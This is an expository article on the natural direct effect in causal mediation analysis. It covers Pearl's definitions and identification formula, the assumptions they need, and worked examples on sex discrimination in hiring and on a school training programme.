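# The natural direct effect: Pearl's identification formula and the definition of direct discrimination

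## Causes, mediators and the meaning of a direct effect

In causal inference, the study of cause and effect using data, the natural direct effect measures how much a change in one variable alters another through routes that bypass certain variables between them. Epidemiologists, psychologists and social scientists use it to separate the ways a cause produces its effect. Sex discrimination in hiring has been one of its main examples since 2001.

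Suppose an employer is choosing among applicants for an engineering job. An applicant's sex may affect the choice directly, because the employer prefers a man to a woman with the same record. Sex may also affect the choice through qualifications. If schools steer girls away from engineering, fewer women will apply with engineering degrees, and an employer who looks only at degrees will still hire more men. Either cause could produce the same gap in hiring rates, but they require different remedies. In *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2014) describes a policymaker who must choose between making hiring decisions blind to sex and removing inequality in education. Hiding applicants' sex would not reduce the gap if it comes entirely from qualifications, and school reform would not reduce it if it comes entirely from the employer's preference.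 Since both policies cost money, it helps to know in advance how much each cause contributes.

Discrimination suits depend on the same distinction. Pearl (2001) points out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that the dispute is over whether sex influences the hiring decision directly, not over the effect of sex on qualifications or of qualifications on hiring. The overall gap in hiring rates can be a poor guide to that direct influence. Pearl borrows an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, in which a birth-control pill is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. These two effects may partly cancel. Similarly, a prejudiced employer could hire men and women at equal rates if the women who applied were better qualified.

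### A model of the hiring decision

A structural causal model describes a situation by means of variables, functions and unobserved background factors. Let X be the applicant's sex, with x0 for male and x1 for female. Let M be the applicant's qualifications and Y the employer's decision, 1 for an offer and 0 for a rejection. Each variable has a function that determines its value:

X = fX(UX)

M = fM(X, UM)

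Y = fY(X, M, UY)

The U terms stand for all the other factors that affect M and Y. UM might include parental income and a taste for study, and UY the interviewer's mood. In this model, two women have different qualifications because their background factors differ. Pearl allows the functions to take any form, and investigators rarely know them. Investigators have only records of X, M and Y and the assumptions they are prepared to make.

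Qualifications (M) are a mediator in the hiring model because sex (X) affects them and they affect the decision (Y). A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to those it may directly affect, so this model has the arrows X → M, M → Y and X → Y. Omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because an arrow only allows for a direct effect, while a missing arrow rules it out. Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the model includes. If the employer passes over women because he believes they will soon leave, that belief is a step between sex and the decision, but its influence is part of the arrow X → Y when the model has no variable for it.

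Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside. In the model, this replaces the variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, giving every applicant an engineering degree would replace fM with the constant "degree", while the employer would still decide by fY. Selecting the applicants who already have degrees is different, because they probably also differ from the rest in their background factors. For the direct influence of sex, Pearl's practical version of the intervention is to instruct employers to treat men's applications as though they were women's.

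Potential outcomes are the values that a variable would take under such interventions. For a given applicant, M(x0) is the qualifications she would have had as a man, Y(x0) is the decision she would then have received, and Y(x0, m) is the decision if she were male and had qualifications m. All of them follow from the equations; for example, Y(x0, m) is fY(x0, m, UY). For a woman who applied and was rejected, the records show Y(x1) = 0, but no record of her could show Y(x0). The statistician Paul Holland called this "the fundamental problem of causal inference", as Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) recall in *Challenges in Statistics*. Researchers therefore mostly study averages over a population, which they write with the letter E. The total effect of sex on hiring, through both routes together, is the average of Y(x1) minus Y(x0).

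### Confounders and identification

Even averages can mislead when there is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them associated even where neither affects the other. A confounder can distort a measure of direct discrimination that compares men and women with the same qualifications. Suppose half the men and half the women are ambitious. Half of the ambitious men get a degree, and so do half of the other men. Women face more obstacles, so 80% of the ambitious women get a degree but only 20% of the other women do. The employer ignores sex and degrees, notices ambition at interview, and makes offers to 60% of ambitious applicants and 20% of the rest.

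Among men with degrees, 50% are ambitious and 40% get offers. Among women with degrees, 80% are ambitious and 52% get offers. Comparing equally qualified men and women therefore seems to show that the employer favours women by 12 percentage points, even though the employer ignores sex. The error arises because ambition confounds the relationship between the mediator (the degree) and the outcome (the offer), and the comparison holds the mediator fixed without adjusting for ambition. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) showed that this kind of adjustment for the mediator, then the most common way of estimating direct effects, can be biased. Randomising the cause does not solve the problem, because it leaves the common causes of the mediator and outcome in place.

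If the investigator has recorded ambition, as a covariate C, there is a way out. She compares applicants within each level of C and then averages over the levels in proportion to their frequency in the population:

E[Y(x, m)] = Σc E[Y | x, m, c] P(c)

On the right side, E[Y | x, m, c] is the offer rate among applicants of sex x with qualifications m and ambition c, and P(c) is the share of the population with ambition c. For applicants with degrees the sum is 40% for both sexes, so the spurious preference disappears. The causal quantity on the left equals this sum, which contains only observable frequencies, provided that nothing other than C confounds sex or qualifications with the decision. In statistics, identification means showing that such an equality follows from stated assumptions.

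Without a record of ambition, the quantity is not identified, however large the sample. A second employer might ignore ambition and make offers to 40% of men, 52% of women with degrees and 28% of women without. This employer does discriminate, but its records of sex, degrees and offers would match the first employer's exactly. Telling the two apart would require knowledge from outside the data. Cinelli and colleagues point out more generally that identifying assumptions are inherently untestable and must rest on knowledge of the subject.

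### The linear case

Direct and indirect effects are simplest when every equation is linear. Let Y now be a score that the employer gives each applicant, M the applicant's years of relevant experience, and X equal to 0 for men and 1 for women. Pearl's linear model is then

M = αX + UM

Y = βX + γM + UY

Take α = −2, so that being a woman means two years less experience; γ = 3, so that each year is worth three points; and β = −4, the penalty the employer imposes on a woman at any given level of experience. Putting the first equation into the second gives

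Y = (β + αγ)X + γUM + UY

The total effect is β + αγ, or −10 points. The direct effect is β, or −4 points. The indirect effect is αγ, or −6 points, because sex reduces experience by two years and each lost year lowers the score by three points. Making scoring completely blind to sex would close four points of the gap, and equalising experience would close the other six.

This model is unusually convenient because the direct effect is −4 whether one holds experience at two years or at twenty, and because the indirect effect equals the total effect minus the direct one. Subtraction is necessary because no variable can be held fixed to shut off the arrow X → Y and isolate the indirect effect. Researchers estimate these effects by linear regression. To find the indirect effect, they can regress Y on X, regress it again on X and M together, and take the drop in the coefficient of X, or they can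 estimate α and γ separately and multiply them. With linear equations and no unmeasured confounding, both procedures give αγ.

### One interaction term

Now suppose that the employer doubts women mainly when they are inexperienced. The penalty for being a woman then shrinks as experience grows, and the equation for the score needs a term in which X and M multiply each other:

Y = βX + γM + δXM + UY

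Suppose β = −10 and δ = 1, with α = −2 and γ = 3 as before. Suppose also that the applicants would average eight years' experience if all were men and six if all were women. Changing X from 0 to 1 while holding experience at m changes the score by β + δm, so the direct effect now depends on the value of m.

| Experience held at | Average direct effect on the score |
|---|---|
| 0 years for everyone | −10 |
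| 10 years for everyone | 0 |
| Each applicant's level if male | −2 |
| Each applicant's level if female | −4 |

All of these numbers are correct. The figure of −10 is relevant to a firm that recruits only beginners, and the figure of 0 to one that recruits only people with ten years of experience. The figure of −2 is the natural direct effect, the average change in score if the employer treated men's applications as though they came from women, with the men's experience left as it was. Its definition needs a nested counterfactual, which is a potential outcome under one value of X with the mediator set to the value it would have had under the other. The instruction to "hold the mediator fixed" does not specify which of the four is meant. Pearl advised in 2001 that in nonlinear systems the values at which the mediator is held should represent the policy under study.

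The arithmetic of the linear case also fails. The average score is 24 if all applicants are men (3 × 8) and 14 if all are women (−10 + 3 × 6 + 6), so the total effect is still −10. Subtracting a direct effect of −2 leaves −8 for the indirect effect, while subtracting −4 leaves −6. Multiplication also gives two answers, because a year of experience now adds three points to a man's score and four to a woman's, so losing two years lowers the score by either six points or eight. Pearl reports that all attempts to extend the difference and product methods to nonlinear systems produced distorted and irreconcilable results.

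Interaction is also fairly common, because hiring decisions are yes or no, and such decisions seldom follow a linear equation. For example, if an employer never hires anyone without a professional licence, sex makes no difference to an unlicensed applicant's chances, even if the employer is strongly prejudiced against women who hold a licence.

### From path analysis to 2001

The linear method began with the American geneticist Sewall Wright's work on guinea pigs. He wanted to know how much heredity and environment each contributed to variation in their coats. A correlation could not settle this because it gives "merely the resultant of all connecting paths of influence", as he wrote in a 1921 paper whose opening is reproduced in *Sewall Wright, path analysis and d-separation* (2016). Wright had devised an alternative in 1918, which Dong (2024) explains in *Wright's path analysis*. He drew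 a diagram of the causes, gave each arrow a coefficient and multiplied the coefficients along each chain of arrows. The correlation between two variables had to equal the sum of these products, which gave him equations to solve. For a randomly mating stock, he attributed 42.2% of the variation to heredity and 57.5% to irregularities in development, which left very little for the environment. The calculation required linear relations and causes that did not interact.

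Statisticians took little notice of path analysis for decades, but social scientists rediscovered it in the 1960s. In 1986 the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published the regression procedure for mediation that now carries their names. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces its antecedents back to 1955. Baron and Kenny's article did not mention the need to control for confounders of the mediator and the outcome. Kenny had recognised that need in earlier work with Charles Judd, but according to Pearl most researchers in psychology and the social sciences later ignored it.

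Robins and Greenland applied counterfactuals to the problem in 1992, with an exposure, an intermediate variable and a disease in place of sex, qualifications and hiring. They showed that randomising the exposure does not separate its direct from its indirect effects, even in a crossover trial, where each subject goes through both conditions. Randomising a second treatment that blocks the intermediate variable's effects does separate them, but only if the exposure and the intermediate never interact to cause disease. If they do interact, this trial cannot separate the effects, but it can still estimate the fraction of exposure-induced disease that controlling the intermediate would prevent.

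By Pearl's account, researchers then neglected natural effects for nine years, regarding them as empty of empirical content. He had shared some of this pessimism, and in his 2000 book he treated the indirect effect as lacking operational meaning. He writes that the social scientist Jacques Hagenaars revived his interest by insisting that social research needed to quantify indirect effects. In his 2001 paper, Pearl defined direct and indirect effects for models of any functional form. He acknowledged that Robins and Greenland had used essentially the same criterion for a direct effect, and he added conditions under which researchers can compute the average effects from experimental or observational data.

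## How the natural direct effect is defined

The natural direct effect (NDE) keeps the mediator at the value each individual would have had before the change in X. The outcome under that arrangement is the nested counterfactual Y(x1, M(x0)). Given the structural model, three steps produce its value for any individual:

1. Find the individual's mediator under the reference value. This is M(x0) = fM(x0, UM), computed with that individual's own background factors.
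2. Switch X from x0 to x1 in the equation for the outcome, leaving UM and UY as they were.
3. Read off the outcome with the mediator kept at its value from step 1, which gives Y(x1, M(x0)) = fY(x1, M(x0), UY).

In the scoring model with an interaction term, a woman with seven years' experience and a UY of zero scores 18 points (−10 + 21 + 7). As a man she would have had nine years' experience and scored 27 (3 × 9). With her sex set to female and her experience to nine years, the employer's equation gives 26 (−10 + 27 + 9). No record could contain the 26, because she would have nine years' experience only if she were a man. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, describe such quantities as cross-world, since they combine the outcome under one value of X with the mediator under another.

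### Total, controlled and natural effects

An individual's natural direct effect is Y(x1, M(x0)) − Y(x0), which for this applicant is 26 − 27, or −1 point. Her total effect is 18 − 27, or −9 points. Averaging over the population gives the quantity that researchers usually mean by the NDE:

NDE = E[Y(x1, M(x0))] − E[Y(x0)]

An average of zero does not rule out individual effects, because gains for some people may cancel losses for others.

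Setting a mediator to the value it would have taken anyway does not change the outcome, so Y(x0) equals Y(x0, M(x0)). This rule, called composition, shows that the mediator has the same value in both terms of the NDE and only X differs, which is why the NDE counts as a direct effect. The natural indirect effect (NIE) instead keeps X at x0 in the equation for the outcome and changes the mediator to the value it would have had under x1.

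| Effect | Definition | What happens to the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(x1)] − E[Y(x0)] | Changes from M(x0) to M(x1) along with X |
| Controlled direct effect at m | E[Y(x1, m)] − E[Y(x0, m)] | Equals m for everyone |
| NDE | E[Y(x1, M(x0))] − E[Y(x0)] | Stays at each individual's M(x0) |
| NIE | E[Y(x0, M(x1))] − E[Y(x0)] | Changes from M(x0) to M(x1) while X stays at x0 |

According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), all notions of a direct effect concern a change in X while the mediator "remained unchanged", but they differ in what those words mean. For the controlled effect, someone intervenes and sets the mediator to m. For the NDE, the mediator somehow takes the value it would have had under x0. The principal stratum direct effect involves no intervention on the mediator. It covers only people whose mediator would be the same under x0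 and x1, so it leaves out every woman whose qualifications would have been different had she been a man. If X changes everyone's mediator, there is nobody left to average over. The NDE covers the whole population and is a single number, whereas there is one controlled effect for every value of m. Both the NDE and the controlled effect presuppose that Y(x, m) is well defined.

The natural direct effect can be zero when a controlled direct effect is not. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he receives a certain drug, and the drug works for him only in the presence of aspirin. Let X be the drug, M the aspirin and Y recovery. Without the drug he takes no aspirin, so M(x0) = 0. Giving him the drug while keeping his aspirin at zero has no effect, so his natural direct effect is zero. With aspirin fixed at an effective dose, the drug cures him, so the controlled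 direct effect at that dose is 1.

If aspirin alone does not cure him, his NIE is zero too, although the total effect of the drug is 1. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a similar example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks the disease jointly with it, and neither has any effect alone. In such cases a zero NDE means only that the arrow X → Y makes no difference at the mediator values that occur under x0. It is not evidence that the arrow is missing.

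### Four applicants

The definitions are easiest to compare when every potential outcome is known, which is possible only in an invented example. Suppose there are four equally common types of applicant, and M is 1 for applicants with the required qualification and 0 for those without it. If the applicants were men, the employer would hire any of the four who was qualified. If they were women, it would hire only applicant 1, perhaps because a manager knows her work, and only if she were qualified.

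| Applicant | M(x0) | M(x1) | Y(x0) | Y(x1) | Y(x1, M(x0)) | Y(x0, M(x1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Applicant 2 would have the qualification as a man but not as a woman. Y(x1, M(x0)) is her outcome if she has the qualification and the employer treats her as a woman. The employer rejects her, so the entry is 0. Y(x0, M(x1)) is her outcome if she lacks the qualification and the employer treats her as a man. The employer rejects her again, this time because she lacks the qualification.

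The averages in the last row give

Total effect = 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50

NDE = 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50

NIE = 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25

The controlled direct effects follow from the hiring rules. If everyone were qualified, the employer would hire all four applicants if they were men but only one if they were women, so the controlled direct effect at M = 1 is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. If nobody were qualified, the employer would hire no one, so the controlled direct effect at M = 0 is zero.

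Applicant 3 accounts for the difference between −0.75 and −0.50. If she were qualified, the employer would reject her as a woman but hire her as a man. She would not have been qualified as a man either, so this prejudice never changes whether she is hired and adds nothing to the NDE. Leaving it out may be right when assessing the employer's record of decisions. The controlled effect is the better measure of how the employer would behave after a training programme that qualified everyone.

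### Why direct and indirect effects need not add up

The NDE and the NIE sum to −0.75, but the total effect is only −0.50, because the NDE and the NIE both count Applicant 2's loss of the job. Either the employer's treatment of women or the missing qualification would be enough for her to lose it, so she contributes −1 to the sum behind each of these effects, but only −1 to the sum behind the total effect. The aspirin patient is the opposite case. His recovery requires both the drug and the aspirin, so neither the direct nor the indirect effect includes it.

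A different relation does hold in every model. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the NDE minus the NIE of the reverse change, from x1 back to x0. The proof begins with the definition of the total effect, then adds and subtracts the average of the nested counterfactual:

Total effect = E[Y(x1)] − E[Y(x0)]

= {E[Y(x1, M(x0))] − E[Y(x0)]} − {E[Y(x1, M(x0))] − E[Y(x1)]}

The first pair of braces contains the NDE. In the second, X stays at x1 while the mediator moves from M(x1) to M(x0), which is exactly the indirect effect of changing X from x1 to x0. Hence

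Total effect = NDE(x0 → x1) − NIE(x1 → x0)

The argument uses only the definitions and composition, so it requires no assumption about confounding or the form of the equations. In the four-applicant table, the reverse NIE is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and subtracting it from the NDE of −0.50 gives the total effect of −0.50. Swapping the roles of the direct and indirect effects gives a second version, in which the total effect is the NIE minus the reverse NDE. The NIE is −0.25 and the reverse NDE is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the total effect is again −0.50.

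In a linear model, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effects, so subtracting the reverse indirect effect is the same as adding the forward one. This is why the direct and indirect effects added up to the total in that case. With interaction, the effects in the two directions can differ in size as well as sign. In the table, treating men as women lowers their hiring rate by 50 points, while treating women as men raises theirs by only 25.

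The direction matters when a policymaker must choose between blind hiring and equal education. Women start with a hiring rate of 25%. If the employer judged them as it judges men but their qualifications stayed the same, it would hire applicants 1 and 4, and the rate would rise to 50%. Giving women the qualifications they would have had as men, without changing the employer's behaviour, would leave the rate at 25%, because applicant 2 would then be qualified but still rejected. Both reforms together would raise the rate to 75%. The NDE starts from men and their qualifications, while the policy would start from women and theirs, so an NDE of −0.50 does not imply that blind hiring alone would close the whole gap.

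Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not yield a satisfactory indirect effect either. Suppose that sex had no influence on qualifications and that each woman in the table had the qualification she would have had as a man. The employer would still hire three of the four if they were men and one if they were women, for a total effect of −0.50. Subtracting the controlled effect of −0.75 would give an indirect effect of +0.25, and subtracting the controlled effect of zero would give −0.50. Nothing passes through qualifications, so the indirect effect should be zero, as the NIE is. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, reject the subtraction partly for this reason.

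The sum does hold if the cause and the mediator do not interact. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* gives a constructed example with no confounding and no individuals in whom the cause and the mediator act only in combination. The total effect is 0.5646, and the direct effect is 0.3793 at either value of the mediator. Subtraction gives an indirect effect of 0.1853, and so does multiplying the cause's effect on the mediator (0.6036) by the mediator's effect on the outcome (0.3070). Without such restrictions, the controlled direct effect need not be a part of the total effect. Among the four applicants, it is −0.75 at M = 1, which is larger in magnitude than the total effect of −0.50.

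### Pure and total versions

Robins and Greenland had already defined effects that do add up. Their "pure direct effect" is the quantity that Pearl later renamed the natural direct effect, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* notes. They paired it with a "total indirect effect", which moves the mediator from M(x0) to M(x1) while X is at x1:

Total indirect effect = E[Y(x1)] − E[Y(x1, M(x0))]

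This is the reverse NIE with its sign changed, so adding it to the NDE gives the total effect. The total effect can also be split into a "total direct effect", E[Y(x1)] − E[Y(x0, M(x1))], and a "pure indirect effect", which is Pearl's NIE. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* explains that each direct effect compares two values of X at the same mediator value, and each indirect effect compares two mediator values at the same X. The pure versions hold the other variable at its reference setting, and the total versions hold it at its setting after the change.

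The pure and total versions differ by a quantity called the mediated interaction. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele included it in a decomposition of the total effect into four parts, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* expresses it in nested counterfactuals. For an individual it is

Y(x1, M(x1)) − Y(x0, M(x1)) − Y(x1, M(x0)) + Y(x0, M(x0))

This is the change in the direct effect when the mediator moves from M(x0) to M(x1). Adding its average to a pure effect gives the corresponding total effect. The same addition accounts for the different answers in the scoring model with an interaction term.

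| Average effect | Four applicants | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect (NDE) | −0.50 | −2 |
| Total indirect effect | 0 | −8 |
| Total direct effect | −0.25 | −4 |
| Pure indirect effect (NIE) | −0.25 | −6 |
| Mediated interaction | +0.25 | −2 |
| Total effect | −0.50 | −10 |

In each column, the total effect equals the sum of the first two rows, the sum of the next two, and the sum of the NDE, the NIE and the mediated interaction. For the four applicants, the interaction is positive because it removes the double counting of applicant 2. In the scoring model, it is negative because women have less experience and the employer's penalty is heavier at low experience. Nabi and Benkeser note that the two pairings give the same direct and indirect effects if X and M do not interact on the additive scale.

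VanderWeele gets the other two parts by splitting the NDE into the controlled direct effect at a chosen level of the mediator and the remainder, called the "reference interaction". With M = 0, the applicants' controlled direct effect is zero and the reference interaction is −0.50. The whole NDE then comes from interaction, because this employer's preference for men has no effect unless the applicant is qualified.

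Some authors define the natural indirect effect as the total effect minus the NDE, a quantity also called the total indirect effect. Pearl objected in 2014 that this definition makes additivity automatic and the indirect effect redundant. He added that, unlike the other effects, the indirect effect defined this way does not represent the change from x0 to x1, which makes it hard to compare with the direct effect. He kept both quantities but interpreted them differently. The total effect minus the NDE measures how much of the response is owed to mediation, and the NIE measures how much mediation could explain by itself. Among the four applicants, qualifications alone would produce half of the gap, but none of the gap is owed to them, because the employer would hire just as few women if they had men's qualifications.

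The direct and indirect shares of an effect therefore depend on which versions of the direct and indirect effects are used. Dividing the NDE by the total effect is a common way to express how much of an effect bypasses the mediator, and here it gives 100%. Dividing the NIE by the total effect gives 50% for the route through qualifications, so the two shares add up to 150% of the gap. Using the total direct effect instead of the NDE gives a direct share of 50%. Nothing in the applicants' potential outcomes makes one of these figures more correct than the others.

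### Disabling a path instead of fixing a variable

Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive and the natural effect descriptive. A doctor who intends to prescribe the same dose of aspirin to every patient needs the controlled effect at that dose, however much aspirin the patients would take if left alone. The natural effect depends on how much they would take if left alone, and it is used to attribute an improvement among treated patients either to the drug itself or to the extra aspirin they take. Measuring it directly would require observing each patient's aspirin intake without the drug, then giving the same patient the drug with aspirin held at that intake. Two randomised groups cannot provide this, so computing the NDE from data requires further assumptions.

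Descriptive effects also bear on policy. In Pearl's fuller version of the example, the drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin to relieve them. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if chemists removed this side effect. The NDE is the relevant quantity, because it holds each patient's aspirin at the level he would take without the drug. A controlled effect is unsuitable because patients would still take different amounts of aspirin for other reasons. For the patient who takes aspirin only when treated, the NDE is zero, because without the headache he would take no aspirin and the drug would no longer work for him.

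In the structural equations, fixing the mediator replaces the whole function fM(X, UM) with a constant m, so everyone has the same value. The NDE replaces only the X inside that function, giving fM(x0, UM), while the equation for Y uses x1. This disables the path from X to M, but the mediator still varies with each person's background factors. Setting everyone's headache to zero would be a different intervention, because it would also remove headaches that the drug did not cause. Pearl uses the same method to define effects along chosen paths in models with several mediators.

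The indirect effect can also describe the result of a policy that disables a path, since an employer can break the arrow X → Y by changing how decisions are made. If the law forbade questions about an applicant's sex, and nothing else in the application revealed it, any remaining difference in hiring would come through qualifications. Pearl also mentions a firm that wants to know what a decision would achieve if the firm hid it from a competitor. The natural direct effect measures this, while the natural indirect effect would measure the result of bluffing, where the competitor reacts to a decision that the firm has not taken.

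Such interventions are practical in some settings. In a placebo study, patients' belief that they are receiving treatment may affect their health. Didelez and colleagues point out that experimenters give everyone an identical tablet, so that the belief arises in the same way in both groups rather than being fixed at some level. They define the natural direct effect without counterfactuals, as the effect of changing X while the mediator continues to arise from the distribution it would have with X at its reference value. They add that the effect is empirically meaningful only if one can explain how to carry out such an intervention.

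One way to explain the natural direct effect (NDE) is to split the cause into parts. Pearl acknowledged in 2001 that a more detailed model could represent a disabled path as an ordinary variable, but he considered this unnatural and unnecessary. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser considered it valuable. Their 2020 paper, *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, develops an account of direct effects that Robins and Richardson had derived from a thought experiment in Pearl's paper. Suppose the drug has one ingredient that causes headaches and another that attacks the disease. A trial could give patients only the second ingredient, and the effect would equal the NDE if the first ingredient affects recovery only through aspirin use and the second does not affect aspirin use. Nabi and Benkeser consider such a division reasonable in carefully engineered settings, such as vaccines in which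 some constituents produce immunity and others produce side effects, but more contentious elsewhere.

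## Pearl's identification formula

Y(x1, M(x0)) cannot be observed for anyone, so Pearl's formula computes its average from the offer rates for women at each level of qualification and the qualifications of men, both of which are in an employer's records. Under certain assumptions, applying the women's offer rates to the men's qualifications gives the rate at which the employer would make offers to men if it treated them as women.

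### Five assumptions

Let C stand for covariates, such as ambition, that neither X nor M affects.

| Assumption | Formal statement | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | If X = x, then M(x) = M. If also M = m, then Y(x, m) = Y. | The recorded decision on a qualified woman is the one she would receive if an intervention set her sex and qualifications to those values. |
| Positivity | Both values of X occur at every c. Any m that occurs with x0 at c also occurs with x1. | Some women hold each qualification that equally ambitious men hold. |
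| No confounding of X with M | M(x0) is independent of X, given C. | Equally ambitious men and women would have the same spread of qualifications if they were all men. |
| No confounding of X and M with Y | Y(x, m) is independent of X given C, and of M given X = x and C. | Apart from ambition, no common cause links sex or qualifications with the decision. |
| Cross-world independence | Y(x1, m) is independent of M(x0), given C. | Among equally ambitious applicants, the qualifications someone would have as a man are unrelated to how the employer would treat that person as a woman with qualifications m. |

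Positivity can fail in ordinary records. If some of the men have served on submarines and none of the women have, the data contain no offer rate for women with that experience, so the formula cannot be evaluated. An experiment that randomised both X and M would satisfy the two no-confounding assumptions by design. *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that no experiment can guarantee cross-world independence, because Y(x1, m) and M(x0) cannot both be observed for the same person.

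### The derivation line by line

First divide the population into groups according to their covariates and the value their mediator would take under x0. The overall average is the average within each group, weighted by the size of the group:

(1) E[Y(x1, M(x0))] = Σc Σm E[Y(x1, M(x0)) | M(x0) = m, c] P(M(x0) = m | c) P(c)

This is the law of total probability and requires no causal assumption. Within a group, everyone's M(x0) equals m, so m can replace it inside the nested counterfactual:

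(2) = Σc Σm E[Y(x1, m) | M(x0) = m, c] P(M(x0) = m | c) P(c)

The outcome is now an ordinary potential outcome, but its average still covers only people whose mediator would be m under x0. Among actual women, nobody can tell who those people are. Cross-world independence solves this problem, because it implies that Y(x1, m) has the same average in that group as among everyone with the same covariates. The condition on M(x0) can therefore go:

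(3) = Σc Σm E[Y(x1, m) | c] P(M(x0) = m | c) P(c)

Next comes the distribution of the mediator. If nothing but C confounds X with M, the people who actually have X = x0 are representative of everyone with the same covariates. By consistency, their recorded mediator is M(x0), and positivity ensures that there are such people:

(4) = Σc Σm E[Y(x1, m) | c] P(m | x0, c) P(c)

The same reasoning applies to the outcome. If nothing but C confounds X and M with Y, people who actually have X = x1 and M = m are representative too. By consistency, their recorded outcome is Y(x1, m), and by positivity some of them exist wherever the formula needs them:

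(5) = Σc Σm E[Y | x1, m, c] P(m | x0, c) P(c)

Everything in line 5 is observable. The other average in the NDE, E[Y(x0)], equals E[Y(x0, M(x0))] by composition, so the same steps apply with x0 in place of x1. Line 3 then requires only that Y(x0, m) be independent of M(x0), which involves a single value of X. Subtracting this average from line 5 gives

NDE = Σc Σm {E[Y | x1, m, c] − E[Y | x0, m, c]} P(m | x0, c) P(c)

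If there is no confounding at all, the covariates drop out:

NDE = Σm {E[Y | x1, m] − E[Y | x0, m]} P(m | x0)

Pearl later named this the mediation formula. For a continuous mediator, an integral replaces the sum over m.

### A weighted average of controlled effects

Under these assumptions, the difference in braces is the controlled direct effect at m among people with covariates c. Pearl therefore interprets the NDE as an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by the distribution of the mediator under x0. Prejudice against women with a particular qualification contributes more to the NDE when that qualification is more common among men.

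In the scoring model with an interaction term, for example, the controlled direct effect is −10 + m points. Averaging it over the men's experience gives the NDE of −2 found earlier, while averaging it over the women's experience gives the total direct effect of −4.

The corresponding formula for the natural indirect effect holds the outcome rates at x0 and changes the distribution of the mediator:

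NIE = Σc Σm E[Y | x0, m, c] {P(m | x1, c) − P(m | x0, c)} P(c)

In the hiring example, Pearl interprets this as the expected change in male hiring if training gave men the same distribution of qualifications as women.

### Homework and exam results

Pearl works through the formula with invented data on an enhanced training programme at a school. X is participation in the programme, M is 1 for pupils who spend more than three hours a week on homework, and Y is 1 for those who pass the exam. He assumes that the data come from a randomised trial and that nothing confounds the relationship between homework and exam results, so he needs no covariates.

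| | Share doing over three hours | Pass rate with over three hours | Pass rate with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the programme (x1) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Outside it (x0) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The programme raises the pass rate by 0.50 among pupils who do a lot of homework and by 0.20 among the rest. Outside the programme, 40% of pupils do a lot of homework and 60% do not, so

NDE = (0.80 − 0.30) × 0.40 + (0.40 − 0.20) × 0.60 = 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32

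For the indirect effect, the pass rates stay at their values outside the programme. Extra homework then adds 0.10, and the programme increases the share of pupils who do it by 0.35:

NIE = (0.75 − 0.40) × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.035

The total effect is the difference between the two groups' overall pass rates. Pupils in the programme pass at a rate of 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70, and those outside it at a rate of 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.24, so

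Total effect = 0.70 − 0.24 = 0.46

The published article misprints this last calculation, with 0.10 where it should have 0.60. The printed line would give 0.56, but the article's stated result of 0.46 is correct.

Pearl imagines two groups of teachers arguing over such data. Some believe the programme works mainly by getting pupils to do more homework, which the school could achieve more cheaply. Others credit the curriculum and think homework alone would do little. The results support the second view. If pupils outside the programme did as much homework as those in it, their pass rate would rise by only 3.5 percentage points, about 8% of the total effect. The programme would still add 32 points if it left homework unchanged. The remaining 14 points, or 30% of the total effect, depend on the increase in homework, but most of that gain occurs only when pupils do the extra homework within the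 programme.

A regression with an interaction term gives the same NDE. Write the pass rate as

E[Y | x, m] = b0 + b1x + b2m + b3xm

with x equal to 1 in the programme and 0 outside it. The four pass rates give b0 = 0.20, b1 = 0.20, b2 = 0.10 and b3 = 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.30. The effect of the programme at homework level m is b1 + b3m, and averaging this over pupils outside the programme gives

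NDE = b1 + b3 E[M | x0] = 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.32

The coefficient b1 is the controlled direct effect for pupils who do little homework, and reporting it as "the direct effect" would understate the NDE by 12 points. When the regressions include covariates, *A First Course in Causal Inference* replaces E[M | x0] with the mediator's predicted value under x0, averaged over the whole population.

If the pupil's sex confounded all three relationships, Pearl would calculate the NDE separately for boys and girls and average the two results, weighting each by that group's share of the population. For example, if the figures above described only boys and the NDE for girls were 0.20, the overall NDE in a school with equal numbers of each would be 0.26.

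### Experimental and observational data

Pearl's 2001 paper gives separate results for different kinds of data. Theorem 1 is about experiments. It assumes cross-world independence, given covariates that neither X nor M affects, and concludes that

NDE = Σc Σm {E[Y(x1, m) | c] − E[Y(x0, m) | c]} P(M(x0) = m | c) P(c)

Two experiments would supply the quantities in line 3 of the derivation. In the school example, the first would randomly assign both the programme and the amount of homework, giving the pass rate for each combination. The second would randomly assign only the programme and record how much homework pupils choose to do without it. Randomisation satisfies the two no-confounding assumptions, leaving cross-world independence as the one substantive assumption.

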